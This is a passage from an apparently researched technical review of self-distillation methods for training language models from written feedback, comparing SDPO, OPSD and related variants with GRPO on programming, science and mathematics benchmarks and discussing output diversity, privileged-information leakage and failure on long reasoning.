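The last modification saves memory. For a response of 8,192 tokens, the limit in these experiments, the student and teacher would each produce about 1.2 billion probabilities. SDPO keeps only the probabilities for the student's K most likely tokens at each position and combines the rest into one. A token outside the student's top K is therefore not adjusted individually, however high a probability the teacher gives it. The programming experiments used the reverse KL with K = 20, so the best-known programming result does not depend on the symmetric Jensen–Shannon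 divergence. The experiments without written feedback used that divergence with K = 100.

### A teacher that reads the solution

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar method for mathematics, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD). The teacher's prompt includes a reference solution from the training data, so the method needs neither an error message nor a successful attempt. The prompt tells the teacher to read the solution and then reason through the problem in its own way. The teacher's parameters stay at their initial values. The student generates one attempt per problem, of at most 1,024 tokens, while the GRPO runs in the same paper used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens.

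OPSD minimizes the forward KL, which moves each logit in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, as Robert and Qader show. In the Python example, the push on the closing bracket would be 0.81 if the student gave it a probability of 4% and 0.85 if the student gave it 0.01%. OPSD can therefore teach tokens that the student would almost never write, where SDPO's reverse KL has little effect. However, positions where the teacher's and student's probabilities differ greatly can dominate training, and many of these involve stylistic words rather than mathematics. Zhao and colleagues cap the contribution of each vocabulary entry to limit this.

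On three mathematics competitions, Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 42.5% after 100 steps of OPSD, while GRPO reached 37.7% at best. For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy rose from 61.8% to 63.4% with OPSD and to 64.0% with GRPO. OPSD generates far fewer tokens than GRPO, but Robert and Qader cite a comparison on Qwen3-8B in which one OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and one GRPO step took 11.2 seconds.

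The reference solution may contribute little to these gains. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and OPSD pairs a teacher in this mode with a student that answers directly. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the training on Qwen3-8B with different teacher prompts. Accuracy with thinking on was 65.0% when the teacher saw the right solution, 65.1% when it saw the solution to a different problem and 65.3% when it saw none. They attribute OPSD's larger gains with thinking off to the student picking up the thinking style.

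### Results on programming problems

The main SDPO experiment used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems published between February and May 2025. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on feedback from half of each problem's tests, then measured how often its programs passed all the tests. The baseline was an improved GRPO with clip-higher and without division by the standard deviation. After 80 steps, accuracy had risen from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts.

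These figures measure how well the model learned to solve problems it had practised. The final tests included unseen test cases, but only for those same problems, and a program that passes half of a problem's tests will usually pass the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.5% without this practice, so the paper's comparison with it is weak evidence of which model is the better programmer.

Adhinarta and colleagues separated the two kinds of generalization by training on half the problems and testing on the other half. They trained three models for 200 steps, with four runs for each method. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

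| Model | SDPO, practised problems with unseen tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

They also reproduced SDPO's lead over GRPO at 80 steps on the problems used for training. GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps on the two Qwen models, but SDPO stayed ahead on Olmo. Splitting the problems left only about 65 for training, which encourages memorization, and SDPO might do better with thousands. However, GRPO still improved on new problems after training on the same 65.

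One possible reason is that the log-ratio is a poor substitute for a reward. The optimal policy π* under a KL penalty, described earlier, satisfies

log( π*(y) / π(y) ) = R(y)/β − log Z

where π is the policy from which the penalty measures distance. If the self-teacher behaved like π*, the SDPO advantages of the tokens in an attempt would add up to its reward, rescaled and shifted by a constant, and SDPO would move the parameters in the same direction as ordinary reinforcement learning. Adhinarta and colleagues estimated the direction that would raise the reward on new problems and compared it with each method's update. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. On Qwen3-8B, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. It was also higher for GRPO on the other two models, though on Qwen3-14B the difference was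 within the margin of error. SDPO's updates varied much less from run to run, so the feedback did give a steady signal, but following it did not reliably help on new problems.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that moving a student towards a teacher that sees feedback can fail to improve the student, even when the teacher earns a higher average reward. For instance, a teacher that is given the answer can skip most of the working and still be right, but a student that learns to skip the working has to guess because it doesn't have the answer.

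### When the only feedback is a score

SDPO also works where the environment returns only a reward, because a successful attempt can serve as feedback for the failed attempts in its group. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions in four sciences and on a task that requires choosing the right software tool, with separate problems for training and testing. They trained each method for five hours on the same hardware. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% across the five tasks and two models.

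| Task | Qwen3-8B: GRPO / SDPO | Olmo3-7B-Instruct: GRPO / SDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 74.5 / 80.9% | 56.7 / 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7 / 75.6% | 63.3 / 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9 / 56.8% | 55.8 / 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1 / 78.4% | 75.0 / 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7 / 68.5% | 65.0 / 62.1% |

Most of the advantage comes from chemistry. In the other eight comparisons, SDPO leads by an average of only 0.4 points. Part of Olmo's large gain in chemistry comes from using one GRPO configuration for all tasks, since GRPO reached 67.7% with its best settings for chemistry. SDPO's responses were about a third as long as GRPO's when both made the same number of updates per batch. In one chemistry example, SDPO answered correctly in 764 tokens, while GRPO gave a wrong answer in 5,549 tokens and used "Wait" 25 times.

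SDPO's advantage over GRPO varies between later comparisons on the same science questions. With Qwen3-8B, Adhinarta and colleagues report averages over the four sciences of 69.2% for SDPO and 67.1% for GRPO. *I-SDPO* (2026) reports 65.7% and 56.7%. The SDPO results are fairly close, so much of the variation comes from GRPO's scores. Adhinarta and colleagues also found a difference that tests on a single subject would miss. Training on one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other subjects and tool use by 7 to 17 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly.

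This version of SDPO still needs at least one success, because if all eight attempts fail and the environment returns only zeros, the teacher has no solution or error message to read. Written feedback removes this limit because a failed program produces an error message even if no attempt has ever succeeded. *I-SDPO* argues that self-distillation is most useful while the rewards are all the same, and that the teacher's biases can interfere once the model starts to succeed. Its version restricts self-distillation accordingly and averaged 70.3% on the science questions.

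### Which part of the method helps?

SDPO uses more information than GRPO and also assigns credit to individual tokens. To separate these effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged all of an attempt's SDPO advantages into one number and gave it to every token, as GRPO does with its advantage. This version still clearly outperformed GRPO on the programming problems, so the feedback helps even when reduced to one number per attempt. Two failed attempts earn the same reward, but their averages can differ because the feedback may conflict with many tokens in one attempt and only a few in the other. Scoring the most likely token at each position separately gave better results, and scoring the 100 most likely tokens gave the best, so credit for individual tokens adds to the gain.

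Having the teacher score the student's own text also worked better than training the student to imitate text the teacher wrote. When Hübotter and colleagues had the initial teacher write new answers and trained the student to imitate the successful ones, accuracy reached 42.7%, compared with 48.8% for SDPO. The average score on other tests, such as instruction following and general knowledge, fell from 43.5 to 41.4 with imitation and to 42.4 with SDPO.

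The next comparison varied the information given to the teacher. Accuracy before training is measured on the teacher's own answers, and the student's results cover the first 60 steps.

| In the teacher's prompt | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy | Student's average entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error message | 32.5% | 39.9% | 0.40 |
| Successful attempt from the group | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.41 |
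| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% | 0.38 |
| Both, plus the student's original attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% | 0.23 |

Error messages alone did no better than GRPO, which reached 41.2% in 80 steps. Combining them with successful attempts probably works well because the teacher gets a successful attempt on problems where one exists, and an error message on problems where every attempt failed. The student also ended up much more accurate than its initial teacher.

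More information in the prompt can lower token entropy. Adding the student's original attempt to the teacher's prompt cut entropy from 0.38 to 0.23 and made accuracy worse. The teacher always scores this attempt, but here it also read a copy beforehand. Language models tend to repeat text they have just read, so the teacher scored the student's choices too favourably. When the teacher wrote its own answers, 30% of them produced the same test output as the original attempt, compared with 10% without the copy.

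### Dependence on model size

A model can only teach itself if it can work out from the feedback what went wrong. In the Qwen3 family, SDPO's lead over GRPO was slight for small models and grew with size. With Qwen2.5-Instruct, SDPO won at 7 billion parameters but lost to GRPO at 1.5 billion. Hübotter and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the two advantages:

A = 0.9 · A(GRPO) + 0.1 · A(SDPO)

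On Qwen3-0.6B, this combination worked much better than SDPO alone, presumably because the reward corrects some of a weak teacher's mistakes. On Qwen3-8B, it did slightly worse. The models had practised the problems used in all these comparisons, so the results show that larger models learn more from feedback on a given problem, but not whether they generalize better.

### Training on a single hard problem

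In *test-time self-distillation*, the model trains on the test problem itself, which is acceptable when the aim is to solve that one problem. The model attempts the problem 16 times, updates its parameters from the feedback and repeats this until a program passes. GRPO cannot learn from these failed attempts, because its advantages stay at zero until the first success.

Hübotter and colleagues chose 19 LiveCodeBench problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 50% chance of succeeding in 64 attempts. On nine of these, which they call very hard, the chance was below 3%. One alternative to self-distillation was to keep sampling from the unchanged model. Another was a single long conversation in which the model saw the feedback on its earlier attempts, up to 32,000 tokens. The table gives the chance of finding a solution within 2,750 attempts.

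| Method | 19 hard problems | Nine very hard problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test-time self-distillation | 78% | 53.2% |
| Repeated sampling | 72.3% | 41.5% |
| Long conversation | 68.4% | 35.6% |

On the very hard problems, self-distillation needed about a third as many attempts as the other methods to reach a 22% chance of success. That comparison is close to the most favorable one for self-distillation. The average number of attempts before the first solution fell only from 2,180 with repeated sampling to 1,739 with self-distillation, counting failures as 2,750. Self-distillation was more than 13 times as fast on two of the 19 problems but slower than repeated sampling on seven. These problems exclude any that no method solved, so the success rates would be lower on an unfiltered set.

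Even so, the experiment is good evidence that written feedback can help before the model receives any reward. For 15 of the 19 problems, the initial teacher never wrote a correct program after reading feedback on one attempt, so the student could not copy a solution from it. Repeated small corrections were still enough to reach a correct program. On one problem, self-distillation first found a solution after 321 attempts, or about 20 updates, while neither alternative found one within 2,750 attempts.

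## Does learning from richer feedback keep outputs varied?

Self-distillation can make a model's answers less varied when the teacher's prompt contains a correct answer, because the teacher then favours attempts that resemble it. In experiments by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, self-distilled models matched or beat GRPO on average accuracy but gained much less from extra attempts. Error messages and critiques may reduce variety less, since they need not favour one solution over another. But the main studies of such feedback report accuracy or token entropy, and neither measure shows whether a model still finds different solutions.

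### How one correct answer crowds out others

SDPO often shows the teacher a successful attempt from the same group, an arrangement that Nicolicioiu and colleagues call self-distillation with *sampled demonstrations*. Suppose a problem has a common solution and a rare one, both correct. The common solution is more likely to be the demonstration, and the teacher tends to give higher probability to text that resembles its prompt. The teacher therefore boosts the common solution more often than the rare one, although both would earn the same reward.

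To find out where this leads, they derive the policy that best satisfies the training objective. In their analysis, the teacher is the unchanged starting model π₀ with a demonstration c in its prompt, and the student π minimizes

average over c of KL( π ‖ π₀(· | c) ) + β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second holds it near the starting model. Now define

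i(y; c) = log( π₀(y | c) / π₀(y) )

which measures how much the demonstration raises the log-probability of an answer y. This quantity is called *pointwise conditional mutual information*. (It is conditional because every probability also depends on the problem, which the notation leaves out.) Since log π₀(y | c) equals log π₀(y) + i(y; c), the objective becomes

(1 + β) · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) − Σ π(y) · ī(y)

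where ī(y) is the average of i(y; c) over the demonstrations. Minimizing this is the same as maximizing an average reward under a KL penalty, with ī(y) as the reward and 1 + β as the penalty weight. The optimum therefore has the form derived earlier for that problem:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( ī(y) / (1 + β) ) / Z

With a 0-or-1 reward, two correct answers keep their original ratio. Here they keep it only if the demonstrations support both equally on average. For two correct answers A and B,

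π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) · exp( (ī(A) − ī(B)) / (1 + β) )

Suppose the starting model gives A twice the probability of B, so A is the demonstration two thirds of the time, and reading either answer multiplies the teacher's odds for that answer by four. The teacher's ratio of A to B is then 8 to 1 after reading A and 1 to 2 after reading B. The difference i(A; c) − i(B; c) is +1.39 after reading A and −1.39 after reading B, which averages 0.46. The optimal ratio is 2 · exp(0.46), or about 3.2 to 1, with β = 0, and 2.5 to 1 with β = 1. A larger penalty brings the ratio closer to the original 2 to 1 but not below it.

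The proof assumes a fixed teacher, but in practice the teacher slowly follows the student, and the student supplies new demonstrations. If the trained model in the example became the next teacher, with the same factor of four and β = 0, the ratio would rise from 3.2 to 6.5 in the second round and 18 in the third. Real training doesn't reach the optimum in every round, so these figures show which way the ratio moves but not how fast.

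### A toy problem and a graph task

Nicolicioiu and colleagues first tested the idea on the toy problem described earlier, where two of four blocks of actions earn a reward. They built the teacher by multiplying the student's probabilities by a bell-shaped curve centred on a sampled correct action. Self-distillation collapsed onto whichever rewarded block the starting model slightly preferred, at every KL weight they tried, including those that let GRPO cover both. Because they designed the teacher to favour actions near the sampled one, the experiment confirms that such a preference leads to collapse, but not that language models have this preference.

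The graph task is a better test because the teacher is a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. In each graph, more than one category branch, such as birds or fruits, reaches a node with the target name. Correct paths in the training graphs had either 11 or 15 nodes, so a model could earn rewards by learning only the easy ones. The tests included new graphs of the same kind, larger graphs with 20-node paths, and "harder" graphs in which a missing link blocked the way to one of the two targets.

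Self-distillation had good pass@1 on the familiar graphs and the best pass@1 on the larger ones, but its pass@k rose slowly or not at all with more attempts, while GRPO's rose steeply. The self-distilled models failed almost completely on the harder graphs, which the researchers attribute to the models learning only the easy routes.

Semantic diversity, the number of categories across the sampled paths, was lowest after self-distillation. It was somewhat higher with plain GRPO and much higher still with GRPO plus a diversity bonus, which rewards paths for using different categories from the others in their group. This result held across three random seeds and several model sizes, and it is direct evidence that self-distillation reduced the number of strategies in use. The gap between the two GRPO versions also shows that plain GRPO is a modest baseline for diversity.

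### Science questions

The researchers compared GRPO with two versions of self-distillation on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. One version gave the teacher a single correct attempt, and the other averaged the losses from three teachers, each given a different correct attempt where available. The table shows averages over the four subjects and three runs.

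| Model and training method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, one demonstration | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, three demonstrations | 73.4% | 78.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one demonstration | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, three demonstrations | 68.7% | 75.3% |

For Qwen3-8B, the differences in pass@1 are within the variation between runs, but the five-point gap in pass@16 is not. The gap is widest for Olmo in biology, where its accuracy after GRPO rose from 50.2% with one attempt to 80.9% with sixteen. After self-distillation with one demonstration, it rose only from 53.4% to 56.4%, so the model got almost the same questions right every time. In materials science, however, Olmo's pass@16 was higher after self-distillation (84.1%) than after GRPO (79.6%).

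A Qwen3-8B model trained with GRPO scored 71.9 on pass@1 and 83.6 on pass@16, while a separate self-distilled model trained with three demonstrations scored 73.4 and 78.5. Robert and Qader's August 2026 review describes these differences as a rise in pass@1 and a fall in pass@16, which sounds like a comparison of one model before and after self-distillation. The self-distilled model had less to gain from extra attempts than the GRPO model, even though it had higher token entropy, as noted earlier. This comparison doesn't show that self-distillation lowered the model's own pass@16.

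Pass@16 is a poor measure of useful variety on multiple-choice questions, because guessing raises it. With four options, a model that guesses at random has a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@16 of 99%. Some of GRPO's lead may therefore come from inconsistent guessing on questions the model cannot answer. The researchers did not measure semantic diversity on these questions, so the graph task is stronger evidence that self-distillation removes whole strategies.

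### More varied demonstrations did not help

In the worked example, the imbalance disappears if A and B serve as demonstrations equally often, because the average difference in score is then zero. However, using three teachers to make the demonstrations more varied did not raise pass@16.

A second experiment tested the remedy more directly on the graph task. Nicolicioiu and colleagues took correct paths from models trained with the diversity bonus and assembled several sets of demonstrations, some more varied than others. The students trained on these sets all did well on familiar graphs but poorly on the harder ones, and their paths had low semantic diversity however varied the demonstrations were. This suggests that diverse demonstrations are not enough, though Robert and Qader conclude from the same paper that demonstrations need to be diverse as well as correct.

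The sampling of demonstrations is therefore only part of the explanation. The teacher may recognize some solutions more easily than others, whatever the demonstration. It also scores each token without access to the tokens that follow. If an unusual solution shares the demonstration's overall plan but begins differently, the teacher would lower the probability of its first steps before the similarity becomes apparent.

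The form of the loss may matter too, since the proof uses the reverse KL. If the example had only the two answers A and B, minimizing the forward KL with β = 0 would make the student copy the average of the two teachers' probabilities. The ratio would then be about 2.4 to 1 instead of 3.2 to 1, so the common answer would still gain, but by less.

Experiments with separate teacher models support the same conclusion. Robert and Qader cite a comparison on translation, summarization and arithmetic in which reverse KL gave the best performance and the lowest diversity, while forward KL gave the opposite. They also describe a method that adds forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain. In the work that introduced this method, 6.8% of the student's tokens had high entropy after ordinary reverse-KL distillation, compared with 18.5% of the teacher's.

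### Error messages and critiques

Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied only sampled demonstrations, in both their theory and their experiments, and they say that other kinds of feedback may behave very differently. An error message can leave the choice of method open. If a program crashes on an empty list, the message applies equally to a loop-based solution and a recursive one, so it does little to push the teacher toward either. But a critique that sets out a complete solution works much like a demonstration. Their proof covers neither kind of feedback, because it assumes that the information in the teacher's prompt does not depend on the student's attempt.

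Robert and Qader rank the kinds of information a teacher can receive by how much of the solution each presupposes. They consider the final answer and a worked solution the riskiest, a plan or a list of grading criteria safer, and error feedback among the safest. They warn that the literature only partly supports this ranking.

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) provides some support for the idea that richer feedback keeps outputs varied. Kara and Ersoy trained a student model with critiques that follow its own reasoning step by step. According to Robert and Qader, the critic copies the correct steps word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones, in the student's style. With these critiques, the teacher changed the probabilities only where the reasoning failed. With a reference solution in its prompt instead, the teacher pushed for changes at every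 token, including those in correct steps, because the reference used different wording and a different approach.

There is good reason to expect critiques to preserve variety, because a student with an unusual but sound method gets help with that method and no pressure to switch. However, Kara and Ersoy measured the benefit of critiques as average accuracy over twelve attempts, which was 5.3 points higher than with reference solutions and 16.1 points higher than with GRPO. We can't tell from this average whether the twelve attempts used different methods.

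The results for error messages also cover only accuracy and token entropy. In the SDPO experiments on programming problems, the student's entropy was almost the same whether the teacher saw only error messages or only successful attempts.

Models may also learn less from error messages. *H2SD* (Cai, Ma et al., 2026) compared several kinds of feedback on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's failed attempts at logic puzzles. When a program pointed out the errors, training barely changed accuracy on Sudoku (19.3% to 19.5%) and lowered it on Arrow Maze (15.6% to 12.0%). Reference solutions written by a stronger model, Kimi-K2.6, raised accuracy to 62.5% on Sudoku and 24.2% on Arrow Maze. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the feedback least likely to narrow a model's methods may also be the least useful when the model rarely succeeds.

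### Reflection and revised answers

Two studies found more variety when the model used written feedback to produce new answers. One counted distinct outputs, and the other measured only token entropy.

The entropy result comes from *LANPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). During training, the model answers some problems from scratch and others with earlier experience in its prompt. In one version, it reads its own earlier attempt at the same problem, criticizes it and writes a new solution. The prompt omits whether that attempt was correct, because in a preliminary experiment, revealing the right answer raised training accuracy sharply but did not improve test results over GRPO. In the other version, the model reads lessons summarized from attempts at very similar problems. Training then updates the model using a reward, as in GRPO.

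On Qwen2.5-7B, entropy was highest when the model trained with reflection on its own attempts and lowest when it trained with lessons from other problems. The researchers suggest that self-criticism moves the model away from its usual approach, whereas lessons narrow the search. Despite the difference in entropy, the two methods led to similar accuracy. Without help at test time, the model averaged 44.3% on four mathematics benchmarks after training with reflection and 44.7% after training with lessons, compared with 42.8% after GRPO.

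The higher entropy is also hard to interpret. Many training prompts contained an earlier attempt, and part of each response criticized that attempt. The criticism may have varied while the solutions stayed much the same. Measuring pass@k without an earlier attempt in the prompt would be a better test.

*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the study that counted outputs, and it concerns product recommendations. Its method, VerRec, trains a 3-billion-parameter model to predict a shopper's next purchase from earlier ones. A larger model plays the shopper and writes a short review of each suggestion, and the recommender then revises its suggestion. In one example, the recommender suggests *Twilight* to a reader of *The Hobbit* and *Harry Potter*. The simulated reader asks for less romance and more adventure, and the recommender suggests *The Lightning Thief* instead. GRPO trains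 the recommender on the original and revised suggestions together.

Chen and colleagues tested VerRec on purchases of phones and accessories, comparing it with a method that used only numerical rewards. Both methods started from the same model and trained on the same number of suggestions per shopper. VerRec's suggestions covered more product categories, included more distinct products and used a wider range of the tokens that encode products. The variety of products and tokens fell early in training under both methods but stayed higher with VerRec. VerRec also put the right product among its top ten suggestions slightly more often (5.3% of the time, compared with 4.8%).

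These measures describe real variety in the outputs, but apparently only during training, when half of the suggestions were revisions. Each revision follows a review of a particular suggestion, so different reviews would produce different revisions even if the underlying model had become no more varied. The recommender gets no reviews when it is in use. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback widens exploration during training, but much weaker evidence that the trained model gives more varied suggestions without reviews.

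### Limiting the teacher's influence

Another approach keeps the teacher but limits when and how strongly it acts. Two methods of this kind avoided entropy collapse, but their evaluations measured variety only by token entropy.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, add self-distillation to an ordinary reward and a KL penalty. Their method, SDPG, has two controls:

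- The teacher acts only on attempts with a positive advantage, in other words on correct attempts in groups that also contain wrong ones.
- The weight of the distillation loss rises from zero to its maximum over the first 50 steps, then falls steadily to zero at step 400, when training ends. At step 225 it is half the maximum.

The teacher receives the answer, a solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an instruction to derive the answer by a different method if possible. That instruction might itself encourage variety.

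The experiments compared SDPG with GRPO and with RLSD, which uses the teacher only to decide how much each token counts in the reward-based update. On Qwen3-4B, RLSD's entropy fell almost to zero by step 250, while one version of SDPG kept entropy much higher throughout. That version scored 32.7% on AIME 2025 at the end of training, compared with 30.0% for RLSD and 24.2% for GRPO. On Qwen3-1.7B, RLSD's entropy dropped below 0.1, while SDPG's stayed above 0.4.

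Liu and colleagues credit the two controls with preventing the collapse. But their ablations removed the KL penalty and the distillation loss, not the controls, so this explanation is untested. Without the KL penalty, entropy rose and responses shrank to about 2,000 tokens, while accuracy on AIME stayed the same or improved slightly. They interpret the rise in entropy as a drift away from coherent reasoning.

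By contrast, H2SD uses the teacher after a correct attempt only to adjust how much each token counts, by at most 20% in either direction. The reward determines whether the token becomes more or less likely. After a failed attempt, H2SD gives the teacher the reference solution and uses reverse KL to train the student towards the teacher's probabilities. The table compares this method with three alternatives on the 30-billion-parameter model. Calcudoku is a number puzzle with arithmetic rules.

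| Training method | Sudoku | Calcudoku | Arrow Maze | Token entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjust token weights after every attempt | 55.0% | 43.2% | 15.6% | fairly stable |
| Match the teacher after every attempt | 42.5% | 28.7% | 18.5% | collapsed |
| H2SD | 62.5% | 44.0% | 24.2% | fairly stable |
| H2SD with the two roles swapped | 13.4% | 2.8% | 6.4% | collapsed |

Matching the teacher after correct attempts reduced entropy here, yet SDPG kept its entropy while matching its teacher only after correct attempts. One likely reason is that SDPG gives the distillation loss a maximum weight of 0.001 and phases it out, whereas H2SD uses a constant weight of 1. The teachers' inputs also differ, since the teacher in the swapped version is given the student's own correct attempt with an instruction to rephrase it. No experiment has compared the two methods under the same conditions.

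The results for adjusting token weights also conflict. RLSD essentially uses this method, and its entropy collapsed in the SDPG experiments on mathematics but stayed fairly stable in the H2SD experiments on puzzles. A teacher's effect on entropy evidently depends on the model, the task and the teacher's prompt, as well as on the update rule.

The two methods also differ in how they handle sparse rewards. When every attempt in a group fails, SDPG's teacher is inactive, so the method doesn't help with problems the model cannot yet solve, whereas H2SD's teacher remains active. With H2SD, the share of Sudoku groups with no correct attempt fell from 55.5% at the start of training to below 20% after 100 steps, and entropy did not collapse. Cai and colleagues evaluated one response per puzzle, so it is unknown whether the model kept a range of ways to solve the puzzles.

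## When does learning from richer feedback fail or mislead?

Self-distillation has failed most clearly on mathematics problems that take thousands of tokens to solve. Researchers can also wrongly credit the feedback when self-distillation succeeds, because some of the reported gains appear even when the teacher receives no solution or the wrong one.

### Failures on long mathematical reasoning

In *STEPS*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on up to 30,000 mathematics problems, using SDPO and SRPO, a variant that applies self-distillation to failed attempts and GRPO to correct ones. They tried more than twelve configurations, varying the learning rate, the batch size, the type of divergence and the speed of teacher updates. Responses became shorter and token entropy rose within 150 to 200 steps. In the main runs, validation accuracy fell by 18 to 19 points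 from an early peak, while GRPO stayed stable on the same data.

The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks for the Qwen models and four for the others, using the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy in each run. The last column shows results for the paper's own method, which limits self-distillation to selected tokens and the first 40 steps.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | SDPO | SRPO | STEPS |
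| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.0% | 78.8% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8% | 57.7% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 60.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 66.6% | 69.5% | 50.5% | – | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.0% | 28.7% | 29.6% | – | 30.1% |

Stopping early would not have prevented the decline in these runs. The SDPO checkpoint for Qwen3-8B, from step 35, was already 15 points below the starting model. Entropy was rising, so monitoring it for collapse would not have revealed the problem either.

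Llama is the exception, and it has no thinking mode. Robert and Qader cite a study with a similar split, in which information about the solution lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to a relative 17% but helped instruction-tuned models.

SDPO can also fail much faster. In *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), SDPO's training score on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, dropped to zero within 20 steps, and its responses grew longer instead of shorter. SDPO's learning rate, set as its developers recommend, was ten times GRPO's, so excessively large updates may have contributed.

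### Fewer words of doubt

One proposed cause is that having the solution in its prompt makes the teacher write more confidently, and the student learns the same style. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solve 100 fairly hard problems with different information in its prompt. They counted how often it used ten words that express doubt or checking, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

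| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its long reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer that the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The confident style is harmless while the solution is in the prompt, but it may lower accuracy when the solution is absent. Fine-tuning the model on 800 correct responses it had written without help changed its accuracy on AIME 2024 little, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Fine-tuning it on 800 correct responses it had written with the full solution in the prompt lowered accuracy to 20.2%. However, the responses in the second set were only about a sixth as long, so the drop could come from shorter reasoning in general rather than the confident style.

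SDPO with the full solution in the teacher's prompt lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw the solution without its long reasoning. To test more directly whether suppressing doubt lowers accuracy, Kim, Luo and colleagues trained with GRPO but gave every word of doubt an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct attempts. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. Suppressing these words can therefore lower accuracy, but this test also doesn't show whether the cause is less doubt or shorter responses.

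Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found evidence against a simple version of this explanation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on short, direct answers in one setup and on long thinking responses in another. Training on short answers improved the model and training on long responses made it worse, yet the teacher lowered the probability of words expressing doubt in both setups. When they relaxed the training loss at those words, the student used them about as often as before. The explanation also fits poorly with the base model's failure, because that model's responses became longer.

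Self-distillation has worked well on other tasks, possibly because those tasks are narrower. Kim, Luo and colleagues point out that the chemistry questions in the SDPO experiments come from only six problem types and the set of programming problems was small. They trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On AIME 2024, which was not in the training set, accuracy fell most when SDPO used small training sets. Even with the full set of about 14,000 problems, the model ended below its starting accuracy. This agrees with the earlier finding that SDPO improved performance on programming problems used in training but not on new ones.

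### Writing as if the answer were known

Suppressed doubt is one form of a wider problem, the *leakage* of privileged information, in which the student learns to write as if it had seen the solution.

Suppose half of the training problems need method A and half need method B, but the problem statement doesn't indicate which. At first, the student tries both methods 90% of the time and is usually right. The teacher is given the solution, so it assigns 98% probability to the right method and 1% each to the wrong method and to trying both. Under a forward KL, the student best matches the teacher by averaging its distributions across the two kinds of problem, which gives 49.5% to each method and 1% to trying both. The student now almost always tries only one method, and about half the time it is the wrong one.

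Imitation fails when the student cannot recover the information its teacher has, a problem Robert and Qader trace to earlier work on robots. A driving system with only a camera could still learn from a teacher that had the exact position of everything in the scene, because the student could work out those positions from the image.

Even a strong teacher can become less useful after seeing the solution. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to match a stronger 4-billion-parameter model. The student averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks when the teacher saw only the problem, and 51.2% when it also saw a correct solution. Robert and Qader cite another comparison with a separate teacher, in which students scored 63.0% on an exam benchmark when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5% when it had the final answer and 71.3%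 when it had hints for each step.

One remedy is to show the teacher only the first half of a solution, then move its probabilities 60% of the way towards what they would be with the full solution. Robert and Qader report that this reduced shortcuts by more than 20%. A second remedy estimates the leak by giving a teacher the answer without the problem. Anything this teacher assigns high probability cannot come from reasoning about the problem, so the method removes it from the training signal.

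### Would empty or wrong information work as well?

A gain over the starting model doesn't show that the student learned from the feedback. The best check is to repeat the training without the feedback, or with feedback from another problem. Zhang and colleagues did this for Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives the change in accuracy on new mathematics problems after 100 training steps.

| Extra information for the teacher | Change in accuracy |
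| --- | --- |
| None | +1.8 points |
| Answer to a different problem | +1.7 |
| Correct answer | +2.4 |
| Polished solution | +3.1 |
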